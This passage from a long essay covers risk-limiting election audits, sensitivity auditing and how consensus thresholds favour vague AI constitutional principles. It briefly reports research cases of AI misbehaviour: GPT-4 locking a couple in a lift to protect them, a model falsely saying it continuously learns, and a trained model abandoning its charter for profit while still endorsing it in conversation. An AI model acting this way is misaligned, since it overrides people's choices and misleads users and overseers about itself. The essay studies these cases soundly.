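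Stark's auditors start by assuming that the reported outcome is wrong and stop only when the ballots contradict that assumption. If the sample is too small, the outcome remains unconfirmed, as equivalence remains unproven in an equivalence test.

Suppose the machine count shows candidate A beating candidate B by 55 per cent to 45. Officials choose a risk limit of 5 per cent, which is the largest chance they accept of letting a wrong result stand. They can then audit the result using BRAVO, a method from Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012).

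1. Start with the number 1.
2. Draw a paper ballot at random and read it by hand. The same ballot can come up twice.
3. If it is for A, multiply the number by 1.10 (0.55 / 0.50). If it is for B, multiply by 0.90 (0.45 / 0.50).
4. If the number has reached 20 (1 / 0.05), stop and confirm A. Otherwise draw again, or give up sampling and count every ballot by hand.

The multipliers compare how likely each ballot would be if the report were right with how likely it would be in a tie.

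| Ballots drawn | For A | For B | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 0 | 21.1 |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 1.65 |
| 300 | 165 | 135 | 4.49 |
| 600 | 330 | 270 | 20.2 |
| 600 | 318 | 282 | 1.82 |
| 600 | 300 | 300 | 0.05 |

If the reported result is exactly right, the audit takes about 600 ballots on average. This number depends heavily on the margin but hardly at all on the size of the electorate. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes a similar audit with a 10 per cent risk limit, which takes about 120 ballots when the winner has 60 per cent of the vote and about 3,860 when the winner has 52 per cent.

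The 5 per cent guarantee comes from what would happen in a tie. Half of the ballots would multiply the number by 1.10 and half by 0.90, which average 1, so the number would behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts such a game with one dollar has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. If B had won, the number would have a smaller chance of reaching 20.

If the number never reaches 20, officials count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. This can happen even when A won. If A's true share was 51 per cent, for example, the number would usually drift downwards, and officials would spend time on a full count that confirmed A's win.

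Lindeman and Stark warn that people often mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final result is wrong. If one reported result in 100 were wrong, an audit with a 5 per cent limit would leave at most one in 2,000 wrong. The audit cannot make a correct result wrong, because only a full hand count can change the result.

Auditors can check fewer ballots if the machines record how they read each one, because they can then compare those records with the paper ballots. This is called a comparison audit. With a 10 per cent risk limit and a ten-point margin, Lindeman and Stark's formula requires 48 ballots if the auditors find no errors, compared with about 480 for the first method.

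*Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) extended the approach to many other voting rules. Auditors give each ballot a score, chosen so that the reported outcome is right if the average over all ballots is above one half. For a rule that requires 85 per cent agreement, each "agree" scores 1 / (2 × 0.85), or about 0.59, and every other vote scores 0. The average then passes one half exactly when agreement passes 85 per cent.

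### Practice in Colorado and Georgia

Colorado ran its first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017 and has audited every statewide election since. Boulder County's *2025 Coordinated Post-Election Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA)* (2025) reports that 63 of the state's 64 counties take part. The exception is San Juan County, which counts its ballots by hand. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), the state must publish its risk limit at least 32 days before election day. In comparison audits, the limit cannot exceed 5 per cent for statewide contests or 10 per cent for countywide ones. According to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA) FAQs*, the state began with a limit of 9 per cent and has since lowered it to 3 per cent, which it also set for 2025.

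By the tenth day after the election, each county uploads an inventory of its ballots and the machines' record of each one. It also uploads a hash of each file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. On the thirteenth day, officials roll 20 ten-sided dice in a public meeting to generate the random numbers that select the ballots. The counties have already submitted their records by then, so nobody can change those of the selected ballots after the draw.

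Boards of voters nominated by the two main parties then read the ballots. The boards normally exclude county clerks' staff and anyone who interpreted unclear ballots in the same election. If the evidence does not meet the risk limit, the state draws more ballots until it does or the county has counted every ballot.

In 2025, officials rolled the dice for Colorado's audit on 17 November, and the counties finished the audit two days later. The Colorado Secretary of State reported that no audit since 2017 had found a discrepancy caused by a malfunctioning voting system. The most common causes of discrepancies are ordinary mistakes, such as a board fetching the wrong ballot or entering the wrong choice. In 2026, Colorado certified its November election on the 27th, after the audit, with 2,738,648 ballots, according to KUNC's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots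 cast* (2026).

Georgia set a 5 per cent limit for its 2025 audits. In the July runoff for a seat on the Public Service Commission, officials counted 282 batches of ballots by hand, and 280 matched the machine count exactly, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Georgia’s 2025 PSC runoff RLA confirms accurate vote count* (2025). CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) describes an audit of the November 2026 election by Enhanced Voting, an election technology company. The audit covered 1,155 contests and found discrepancies in 204 ballot images among 4.2 million ballots. Its coverage was much wider, but auditors who work from images also need evidence that the images match the paper ballots.

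Georgia's paper ballots pose a further problem. The state's voting machines print a readable list of the voter's choices and a QR code, and the scanner counts the code. Lawmakers banned the use of QR codes in the official count from July 2026, then postponed the ban to January 2027. A hand count of the readable list can reveal a faulty code, but the list may also be wrong. Stark's 2020 paper cites experiments in which voters rarely checked such printouts, even when told to. Even a perfect recount will repeat any mistake on the list that voters did not notice.

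### Claims that someone can recount

A risk-limiting audit needs a trustworthy record, a defined reported outcome and a recount that everyone accepts as final. The Colorado Revised Statutes make the recount final by defining an incorrect outcome as one that differs from what a full recount would give. Lindeman and Stark write that without evidence that nobody altered, added or lost ballots, an audit "might be mere theater".

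| Claim about a public-input process | Record | Full recount |
|---|---|---|
| The selected statements follow from the votes | Votes, opinion groups and formula | Apply the formula to all the votes again |
| Moderators followed their stated rules | Every submitted statement, the rules and the decisions | A second team moderates every statement |
| The menu was fair | None | None |
| The public would have preferred these rules to others | No votes on the other rules | None |

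Organisers can check the selected statements without sampling, because a computer can apply the formula to all 38,252 votes of the 2023 experiment almost instantly. The recount is definitive only if the organisers also save the opinion groups, because Gelauff found that nobody can reproduce Polis's groups from the exported votes. Organisers should also account for every vote they leave out. Colorado requires each county to check that the number of machine records matches the number of ballots in its inventory. A similar check would have explained the gap between 34 and 38 votes per person in the 2023 figures.

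The record of votes is the weak point in auditing a Polis consultation. Voters who mark a paper ballot can check it themselves, but Polis participants have to trust a file that the organisers keep. Organisers could publish a hash of the file when voting closes, then later publish the file and give each participant a private code to find their own votes in it. Even then, participants could only detect changes to their own votes, and would not know whether the organisers had added invented participants.

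Moderation is harder to recount because it takes human judgement, so checking a sample saves work. In 2023, moderators removed roughly 850 statements. Suppose organisers want to show that fewer than 10 per cent of those removals broke the stated rules, and they expect the true figure to be about 2 per cent. A second team would draw removed statements at random and judge each one under the same rules, without seeing the votes.

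The arithmetic is the same as for ballots. The number starts at 1. Each removal that the second team accepts multiplies it by 0.98 / 0.90, or 1.089, and each one that the team rejects multiplies it by 0.02 / 0.10, or 0.2. If the team accepts every removal, the number passes 20 after 36 statements. With one rejected removal it takes 56 statements, and with two it takes 75. If the number never passes 20, the team moderates all 850. The organisers would need a separate sample of the statements that moderators kept, because moderators can also break the rules by being too lenient.

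Two careful moderators will sometimes disagree about whether a statement is "irrelevant". Election auditors have the same difficulty with unclear marks, and the Colorado Secretary of State's *2025 Coordinated Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* lists ambiguous voter intent among the causes of discrepancies. Colorado limits the problem by publishing a guide to interpreting marks. Organisers could publish a similar guide with examples, and count a removal as rejected whenever the second team is split on it. Splits would then make the audit harder to pass, which would give organisers a reason to write clear rules.

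A full hand count can correct an election result, but even moderating every statement a second time cannot correct the result of a public input process. If the second team restores a statement that moderators rejected before anyone saw it, the statement has no votes, and only a new vote can show whether it belongs among the principles. The audit can certify that moderators followed the rules, but it cannot determine how much their mistakes affected the result.

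### Claims that no recount settles

An election audit cannot certify that the right candidates were on the ballot. If officials wrongly kept a popular candidate off, the machines could still count every vote correctly and the election could pass every audit. A public-input process has the same gap, since the stored votes contain no information about statements that were never put to a vote.

A second menu does not fill this gap as a hand count would. Officials know which result to accept when a hand count and a machine count differ, but neither result takes precedence when two defensible menus lead to different rules. The second result is evidence that the choice of menu mattered, but it does not correct the first.

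Organisers can get closer to a real audit by making a smaller claim. Suppose they register 20 menus and claim that a principle passes on at least 18 of them. Running all 20 would be a full count and would settle the claim. If the principle passed on only 17, the chance of it passing on all 12 of a random draw of 12 menus would be 4.9 per cent. Organisers could therefore stop after 12 passes in a row and meet a 5 per cent risk limit. If any of the 12 failed, they would run the other eight.

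This audit is still weaker than an election audit because paper ballots stay the same between counts, while each new menu needs new votes, which vary by chance. It also covers only the 20 registered menus, which may all miss the same problem.

### Fixing the tolerated error and the consequence in advance

The most useful feature of Colorado's election audits to copy is that, before anyone votes, the state publishes how large a chance of error it will accept and what officials must do if the evidence falls short. A county that dislikes the first ballots it checks therefore cannot decide that the sample was good enough. The organisers of the 2023 public-input experiment set neither an acceptable chance of error nor a required response in advance.

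A commitment of this kind is weak if it is easy to change. Colorado's rule lets the Secretary of State alter any of the audit requirements by order, and a developer that audits its own consultation would have even more freedom to change its requirements. Organisers could at least log any change and apply it only to the next round.

If a vote count fails its check, the recount replaces the published result. If moderation fails, the remedy is a second full review and a vote on whatever that review restores. A failed comparison between menus has no set remedy, so organisers have to decide in advance which rule the model will follow if the menus disagree. They can still set the chance of wrongly declaring two menus equivalent, at 5 per cent for example.

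## Auditing the assumptions behind the process

A sensitivity analysis takes its inputs as given, much as an election audit takes the list of candidates as given. The analyst varies the inputs within some range and measures how much the result changes. This cannot show whether the person who chose the inputs left out an important one, or had a reason to. Sensitivity auditing is a wider review that also covers who framed the problem, which assumptions they made and whose interests those assumptions serve.

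The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2025), a handbook for officials who assess proposed EU laws, illustrates what an ordinary analysis covers. A model estimates that an accident at a planned chemical plant would cost between €2 billion and €20 billion. The stock of flammable material accounts for 38 per cent of the variance in the estimate, engineering factors for 15 per cent, and wind speed and direction for most of the rest, so officials know what to investigate if they want a narrower estimate. But the model also assigns a monetary value to human life. An auditor would ask who decided that, and whether people living near the site see the problem as one of cost.

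### The seven rules

*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) sets out seven rules for auditing models that inform policy. The title comes from a novel in which a priest tries to confuse a young man with Latin, and Saltelli and colleagues argue that people sometimes use mathematics in the same way. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) applies the rules to six cases, including the Ecological Footprint, which compares the land needed to support human consumption with the land available. The Ecological Footprint is the basis for Earth Overshoot Day, the date by which humanity is supposed to have used up the year's natural resources.

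| Rule | What it guards against | Findings on the Ecological Footprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check for rhetorical use | Mathematics that impresses or confuses people instead of informing them | Its promoters call it a measure of the planet's limits, but it mostly compares CO₂ emissions with the land available to absorb them |
| 2. Hunt for assumptions | Choices that users of the model have forgotten or never knew about | It ignores the fact that ageing forests absorb less CO₂ |
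| 3. Detect "garbage in, garbage out" | Understating uncertainty to make a result look firm, or exaggerating it to block a decision | It has no margin of error for how much the land can produce |
| 4. Find sensitive assumptions before critics do | A result that collapses when an outsider changes an assumption | Its publishers leave the uncertainty unexamined |
| 5. Aim for transparency | Results that outsiders cannot reproduce or question | Outsiders must request the workbook behind the factors that convert types of land into a common unit |
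| 6. Do the right sums | A precise answer to the wrong question | No separate finding |
| 7. Explore all the assumptions together | Testing a few assumptions, or one at a time | It has almost no uncertainty or sensitivity analysis |

The most worrying finding is that replacing a natural forest with a more productive plantation would improve the planet's score while destroying habitats, so a government that used the indicator as a target could do harm. Lo Piano and colleagues report no change to the Footprint as a result of the audit, and considerable disagreement remains about its method.

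### An audit of a Dutch health estimate

Saltelli and colleagues describe another audit in more detail. In 2000, the Health Council of the Netherlands found a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines. The ministry asked RIVM, the national public health institute, how many cases the lines would cause if they were responsible. RIVM combined the number of homes near power lines with risk estimates from international studies and arrived at 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, compared with about 110 cases a year nationwide.

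De Jong and colleagues later analysed the calculation and found 35 assumptions, some of which RIVM had not stated. A workshop that included RIVM's own experts completed the list and ranked the assumptions by their likely effect on the result. The auditors also scored each assumption's pedigree, meaning how well evidence and sound methods support it. The most influential assumptions had the weakest pedigree. The top-ranked assumption was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. Others concerned whether average exposure causes the damage and whether there is a threshold below which exposure is harmless.

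The experts thought the most problematic assumptions were already in the epidemiological risk estimates that RIVM used for its calculation. An analyst who varied only the number of homes would have missed them. The audit did not produce a better figure, but it showed that the existing one depended on several weakly supported claims.

Audits can also change whether people use a model. When experts and stakeholders examined an estimate of the cost of a large accident at a Belgian nuclear reactor, they listed 30 assumptions and picked out the six most critical steps in the calculation. They judged most of those steps questionable, and the stakeholders largely rejected the model as a policy tool.

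### Sensitivity auditing in EU guidance

Tool 65 of the Commission's handbook covers uncertainty and sensitivity analysis. Officials can, but don't have to, extend the analysis to sensitivity auditing when the framing of a problem needs deeper assessment or when stakeholders disagree strongly about its nature. The handbook cites the 2013 journal version of Saltelli and colleagues' paper but does not list the seven rules.

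The contents page of the European Commission's *Better regulation toolbox* still lists the tool and does not mark its chapter as updated. This may change, because the Commission has announced that the handbook will reflect its new measures on lawmaking. In August 2026, EEB's *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* (2026) described the revision as due in "the coming months".

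### Why changing one factor at a time is not enough

Suppose organisers ask a language model to write a statement about a principle, and the statement's group-aware consensus score, based on participants' votes, is 0.80. A version written by another model scores 0.75. The organisers use a cutoff of 0.72, but 0.78 would be equally defensible.

| | Cutoff of 0.72 | Cutoff of 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A (score 0.80) | Adopted | Adopted |
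| Generator B (score 0.75) | Adopted | Rejected |

The organisers start with generator A and the lower cutoff, and the principle scores 0.08 above that cutoff. Changing the generator reduces this margin by 0.05, and raising the cutoff reduces it by 0.06. The principle survives either change alone, but both together reduce the margin by 0.11 and remove it. If the organisers tested only one change at a time, they could report that the result is robust to both choices and miss this reversal.

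Testing design choices one at a time covers a smaller share of the possible designs as the number of choices grows. A process with ten choices of two options each has 1,024 possible designs, and changing one choice at a time from a baseline tests only 11 of them. Lo Piano and colleagues found that most economic evaluations of nutrition and public health policies tested their assumptions one at a time.

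Analysts can instead vary everything together and then work out how much of the variation comes from each choice. The standard measure is the variance-based sensitivity index:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the result and Xᵢ is one design choice. E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result for each option of that choice, taken over all options of the other choices. The index is the share of the total variance that the choice explains by itself.

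In the example, let Y be 1 if the process adopts the principle and 0 if it rejects it, and give the four designs equal weight. The variance of Y is 0.1875. The average result is 1 for generator A and 0.5 for generator B, and the variance of these averages is 0.0625. The generator's index is therefore 0.0625 / 0.1875, or one-third. The cutoff's index is also one-third. The remaining third comes from the interaction between the two choices, which testing one factor at a time cannot measure. A second index, the total effect, adds a choice's interactions to its own share, and is two-thirds for each choice here.

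Changing several assumptions at once is compatible with ICH's advice to change them in a structured way, so that analysts can tell which one mattered, if organisers run every combination or a balanced sample of them. This may add little work, since only a new generator needs new votes. Often only a few choices will matter. In one Canadian model of rivers and land that Lo Piano and colleagues cite, 4 of 100 inputs explained most of the variation in the output.

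A low index can mean that the choice hardly matters, or that the alternatives were too similar, for example because a single generator produced all the menus. Lo Piano and colleagues note the same ambiguity when groups of hydrological models agree. The formula cannot distinguish between these explanations, so somebody has to examine how the organisers chose the alternatives.

### The seven rules applied to OpenAI's 2025 study

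In the study, about 1,000 people ranked model responses, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI had already disclosed, at least in part, most of the weaknesses an auditor would find.

| Rule | Finding | Had OpenAI disclosed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rhetorical use | The summary announces that people "largely agree with the Spec", but participants ranked responses and did not review the Spec | Yes, further down the page |
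| 2. Assumptions | OpenAI preselected the prompts, which shaped the feedback | Yes |
| 2. Assumptions | OpenAI generated three of the four responses to cover different realistic opinions but reports no check that they did | No. It describes the method but does not list this as a limitation |
| 3. Garbage in, garbage out | The error bars on agreement come from resampling and leave out the choice of ranker and prompts | Partly. It warns that another ranker could interpret the Spec differently |
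| 4. Sensitive assumptions | OpenAI reports no test of the ranker without the Spec | Partly. It says that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the ranker |
| 5. Transparency | Outsiders can use the published data but cannot repeat the internal review that decided which changes to adopt | Partly. It describes what the reviewers considered |
| 6. Right sums | Participants judged each behaviour in isolation, while a rule has to balance competing principles | Yes |
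| 7. Joint exploration | OpenAI compared two versions of its automated loop but did not vary the prompts, responses and ranker together | Partly. It calls for tests with other base models |

OpenAI could easily run the missing test under rule 4 by asking the same model to rank the responses without showing it the Spec. If the model still agreed with participants 78 per cent of the time, the reported figure of about 80 per cent would be very little evidence about the Spec. If agreement fell to 60 per cent, OpenAI would have much better evidence that the public supports its rules.

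The choice of responses and the choice of ranker may also interact. When one of four responses is clearly worse than the others, almost any ranker will agree with the public about it, so swapping the ranker might make little difference. Giving the original ranker responses closer in quality might also make little difference, because it has learned what people tend to like. But a ranker without that training could do much worse on the closer responses. OpenAI's list of separate limitations does not show how they combine.

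OpenAI also made the choices at every stage, from the prompts to the final review. It says it is less likely to adopt changes at the higher levels of its instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions take priority. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that override the others. OpenAI set this limit itself, though it may be a sensible safety precaution.

Saltelli and colleagues require an audit to involve an "extended peer community", which includes people with a stake in the issue as well as experts, so they would not accept a table drawn up by one person as a complete audit. For this study, the community could include some of the participants. Asking them which answer they had hoped to see among the four would test the one assumption in the table that OpenAI did not list as a limitation.

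### Objections to auditing

The rules are qualitative, so two auditors may disagree about whether a summary is rhetorical or a range of uncertainty too narrow. Pedigree scores make such judgements more systematic by having auditors rate things like empirical evidence and validation on a five-point scale, but auditors still have to decide which score to give. Saltelli and colleagues accept that people can only judge the rules by how well they serve a particular purpose in a particular case. Disagreements can also suggest useful tests. If auditors disagree about whether the four responses were diverse enough, organisers can add a fifth and see whether the ranking changes.

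Most of the evidence for the method comes from its supporters. Saltelli co-wrote both papers, and Lo Piano and colleagues' case studies draw on earlier critiques by members of the same team. The case studies do not test whether a second team would reach the same findings.

A bigger danger is that people will use audits to discredit results they dislike. If the public voted for strict limits on political persuasion, a company that opposed them could list 35 assumptions behind the vote as grounds for ignoring it. Saltelli and colleagues discuss similar tactics, such as tobacco companies exaggerating doubts about the harm of smoking. Industry groups also exaggerated uncertainty to stop US regulators from tightening exposure limits for beryllium, a toxic metal. Rule 3 therefore covers exaggerated uncertainty as well as hidden uncertainty.

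Lo Piano and colleagues reply that every side in a dispute can use an audit, which forces each to engage with the other's evidence instead of dismissing it. This seems optimistic, because listing assumptions takes much less work than collecting a thousand people's votes. Saltelli and colleagues recommend a better safeguard, which is to concentrate on assumptions that have weak support and strongly affect the result. A critic of the OpenAI study would then have to show that the four responses probably left out a common opinion and that including it would change the outcome. Auditors should examine both sides of a dispute in the same way. In an audit of the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, Saltelli and a co-author criticised both the review and its opponents for lacking a rigorous sensitivity analysis.

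The seven rules don't set a threshold either. Saltelli and colleagues call them a minimum requirement of due diligence and admit that applying them carefully doesn't rule out major blunders. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) suggests that journals and regulators could ask modellers for proof of a sensitivity analysis and, where relevant, an account of the model's purpose, funding, assumptions and omissions. A regulator could easily check whether a developer had supplied these documents, but that check wouldn't distinguish a good account from a poor one.

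A numerical threshold has a different weakness, since a developer can pass it by choosing 29 designs that all share one flaw. Organisers could reduce both problems by holding the audit first and using it to decide which designs the stability check must include. They would register the list before anyone votes, then apply the threshold to those designs. For OpenAI's study, the list would have included a ranker without the Spec and responses written by people outside the company.

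## Why stability requirements favour vague principles

People rarely argue about a rule that commits nobody to anything in particular, so if a developer sets a robustness threshold and adopts only principles that pass under many designs, the final list may be stable mainly because it is vague.

### How the filter works

Suppose that 95 per cent of each of two opinion groups agree that "The AI should be honest". The group-aware consensus score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. A more specific rule about honesty might require the AI to point out a serious flaw in a business plan even if the user only asked for help with the spelling. If 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other agree with that rule, it scores 0.48, far below the 2023 cutoff of 0.723.

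The broad statement scores well partly because people can agree with it for incompatible reasons. Someone who thinks an honest AI volunteers bad news and someone who thinks it only has to avoid lying will both vote "agree" on the broad statement, but only one of them will agree with the business-plan rule.

The gap grows if a principle has to pass on several menus. If it passes on each menu independently with probability p, its chance of passing on all M menus is p^M. The last column of the table assumes that organisers start with equal numbers of both kinds of principle.

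| Menus | Survival with a 95% chance on each | Survival with a 70% chance on each | Share of the final list with a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| 5 | 77% | 17% | 82% |
| 10 | 60% | 3% | 95% |

Very little disagreement is enough to put a principle in the 70 per cent column. With as many votes per statement as in 2023, a principle that 89 per cent of each group supports has about a 95 per cent chance of passing the cutoff, and one that 87 per cent support has about a 70 per cent chance. Over five menus, the first would therefore usually pass every time, while the second would usually fail at least once. Collecting more votes would help the second principle, since its true score is above the cutoff, but it would not help the business-plan rule.

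Real menus are not fully independent. If a principle that passed on one menu always passed on the others, the survival rates would stay at 95 and 70 per cent. The true rates probably lie between those figures and the rates for fully independent menus.

Vague principles are also more likely to reappear if a second group is asked for suggestions. In 2023, the organisers merged ten statements about objectivity and thirteen about reliability and honesty, so another thousand people would almost certainly have suggested both ideas. They might not have thought of the public constitution's more specific principle about users who try to trick the model by claiming that it is in training mode. Organisers comparing the two lists could also match a principle as vague as "be good" with almost anything.

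### What passed and failed in 2023

Anthropic's experiment used one menu, so it shows the effect of a consensus score without any stability requirement. Huang and colleagues tagged eight of their 21 seed statements as potentially controversial. None of the eight reached the constitution in anything like its original wording, while nine of the other 13 did.

Two of the eight were opposing statements, one ranking the common good above individual rights and the other ranking individual rights first. Both failed for lack of consensus across the opinion groups. Both ideas still entered the constitution, but neither was ranked against anything. Principle 45 favours the response that most encourages the common good, and principle 75 favours the one that "most respects human autonomy". If a user asks for help with a letter to get out of a vaccination rule at work, principle 45 is a reason to discourage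 the user and principle 75 is a reason to write the letter. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

Other successful principles give a model almost no direction. They favour the response that is "most worthwhile", "most acceptable" or "as smart as possible", or that has "the most good qualities". Anthropic's own constitution also has vague principles, but six of its 58 include a limit. Three discourage medical, legal or financial advice but allow general discussion of those subjects, and three favour harmless answers that do not sound preachy, condescending or over-reactive. None of the 75 public principles has such a limit. This may be partly because of the format, in which participants read many short statements before writing their own.

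The consensus score removes disputed statements, whether or not they are precise. The vague seed statement that the AI should support democracy did not make the list, but the fairly specific principle that the AI should identify itself as an AI did. A precise rule can therefore survive if few people object to it, but on subjects where people disagree, a statement usually has to be vague to survive.

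### How well vague principles guide a model

A vague principle can still have a large effect. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained models at Anthropic on a single general principle, roughly that the AI should do what is best for humanity. The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in goals such as power, though more detailed constitutions gave finer control over specific harms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, citing the same study, adds that a model interprets a phrase like "good for humanity" using its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to detect before release.

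Different models interpret the same phrase differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) criticise the public principles on "worthwhile" and "acceptable" responses as too vague to follow, but they tested Anthropic's own principles. They reworded 56 of these as rules and asked five open-source models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the five models agreed unanimously in fewer than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, on universal equality and on desiring only humanity's benefit, they agreed unanimously in fewer than 15 per cent.

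Unanimity among five models is a demanding test, since models that each made independent mistakes 13 per cent of the time would also fail to agree in half of the cases. Some disagreement probably also arose because a rule about universal equality has no clear application to, say, a request for help with a spreadsheet. But disagreement in 85 per cent of cases would require error rates of about 32 per cent, which is hard to attribute to random mistakes.

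More detail does not remove the problem. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested OpenAI's Model Spec, which is much longer than either constitution. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. One asked for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would halve its IT costs. Twelve models from four companies gave substantially different responses to more than 70,000 of the requests.

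Zhang and colleagues then asked three models to judge whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with the Spec. Where the five models' responses were most alike, all five failed on 0.7 per cent of requests. Where they differed most, all five failed on 9.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take the higher rate as a sign of faults in the Spec, since some of five very different responses should comply with a clear rule. Any two judges gave the same verdict 68 to 77 per cent of the time, and overall agreement among the three (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.42, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In one case where they disagreed, a parent had asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. One judge saw no falsehood in it, while another considered the omission a breach of the Spec's requirement for accuracy.

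Models in the 2023 experiment also interpreted some principles in unexpected ways. One public principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the model trained on the public constitution whether it could learn new things, it answered that it was "designed to continuously learn and improve". The model trained on Anthropic's constitution replied, more accurately, that it did not learn from new experiences. Participants who supported the principle presumably did not want the model to make a false claim about itself.

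The principles on objectivity had mixed effects. The public model stated plainly that the moon landings were real, but when asked whether climate change was real, it declined to judge and reported the scientific consensus. These are single exchanges that the researchers selected, so they don't show how often the model responds this way.

A developer's training examples may matter more than the wording of a rule. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional charter with seven rules for choosing ships' crews, then on examples that demonstrated only five of the rules. The largest model followed the other two rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model not trained on the charter documents.

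In another experiment, following the charter and maximising profit led to the same answer in every training example. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit, and the figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

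The charter's rules were precise, the setting was artificial, and the researchers accept that AI companies may train their models differently. But if so few examples can override precise rules, they could probably also determine what a vague rule means, since more examples are compatible with a vague rule.

### The case for vagueness

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended what he calls incompletely theorised agreements, in which people agree on something without agreeing on the reasons for it or on everything that follows from it. People with very different views can accept a constitutional right to free speech because it leaves open what the right covers. They can then live under the same rules and argue about particular cases as they arise. On this view, the principle "be honest" in a public constitution records a real agreement, and a more precise principle would overstate how much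 people agree.

He et al. describe similar reasons for vague laws. Legislators are more willing to pass a law that can be read in several ways, because each can expect their own reading to prevail. Broad standards also adapt better to unforeseen circumstances, whereas precise rules for AI go out of date. Whether a rule about reporting illegal activity makes sense depends on what a model can do, but a principle about honesty applies to any model.

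But Sunstein was mainly interested in agreements about particular outcomes, where people support the same decision for different reasons. Two people might agree that a model should refuse to help a stalker find a victim's address, one because of privacy and the other because of safety. That kind of agreement settles what the model should do, whereas agreement on an abstract principle leaves somebody else to decide.

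### Who fills in the meaning

Courts interpret vague laws in public. They give reasons and usually follow earlier rulings, and a higher court can correct them. AI training has no comparable safeguards, as He and colleagues point out. In Constitutional AI, the developer chooses which model compares the responses and which instructions and requests that model receives. *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites research by Buyl and colleagues finding that unclear or conflicting principles leave considerable discretion to the people and algorithms that rank responses.

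A conversation that He and colleagues had with GPT-4 shows how broadly a model can interpret a principle. They told the model to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to allow harm through inaction. They added that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety. The public constitution includes a principle worded almost exactly like Asimov's first law. Many participants would probably say they never meant it to justify locking people up.

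A stability requirement limits the organisers' power over the menu. But if it also removes every principle that settles a dispute, the developer gains power, because it decides what the remaining principles mean. If authority depends on an equal say, as Thomas Christiano argues, the public may be no better off. The developer's influence is also harder to see, because the published list does have broad support.

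### Concrete cases instead of principles

Organisers could ask people to judge what a model should do in particular situations. Huang and colleagues suggest this for future work, partly because people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. Hypothetical votes on three cases show how much people who support honesty might disagree about what it requires.

| Case | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Score |
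|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows of no source for a claim and says so | 97% | 96% | 0.93 |
| A user asks for help with the spelling in a business plan, and the model also points out a serious flaw | 80% | 60% | 0.48 |
| A child asks whether Father Christmas is real, and the model says no | 40% | 30% | 0.12 |

These votes would let a developer say that the public opposes invented sources. They would not support a duty to volunteer criticism.

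The main drawback of voting on cases is that they cover less than principles do. A developer has to generalise from the cases, as OpenAI's researchers did when they turned rankings into amendments, and participants may not accept the generalisation. The experiment by Baines and colleagues suggests that models also generalise unreliably to rules that no example demonstrates. The public would also lose a text that it can read in ten minutes. Finally, organisers would need about 8,200 people per menu. Three cases for each of 75 principles would make 225 cases, and a 5-point equivalence test needs 1,380 votes per case when 72 per cent approve. Each person would cast 38 votes.

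A developer choosing the cases could pick easy ones on which everyone agrees, and the result would be as uninformative as a vague principle. The most useful cases are those on which reasonable readings of the principle differ. Organisers can find likely ones with little effort by looking for requests on which several judge models give different verdicts.

### Statements that name a trade-off

Organisers could instead require each statement to include its trade-off. "The AI should be honest" would become "The AI should be honest even when the truth will upset the user." People would be less likely to agree without considering the trade-off, but the two opposed seed statements of 2023 had this form and both failed. On the most disputed subjects, the requirement could leave the public's list empty, and the developer would decide alone.

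Narrower trade-offs might do better than the two seed statements, which both ranked one value above another in every situation, something few people believe. A statement that the AI should help with the vaccination letter but mention the risk to colleagues commits people to much less. The organisers would still choose which trade-off to present, and they could get almost any principle rejected by pairing it with an extreme consequence, such as honesty that leads to a death.

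Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a milder version, in which each group statement drafted by a language model must include a "tension" line naming the value conflicts the group left unresolved. A public constitution could then read: "The AI should be honest. Participants disagreed about whether it should volunteer bad news." This keeps the broad agreement and shows where the developer is filling a gap. But the model still has to do something when the conflict arises, so the developer still decides what it does and only loses the ability to attribute that decision to the public. Nobody has yet tested the proposal.

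### A minimum specificity score

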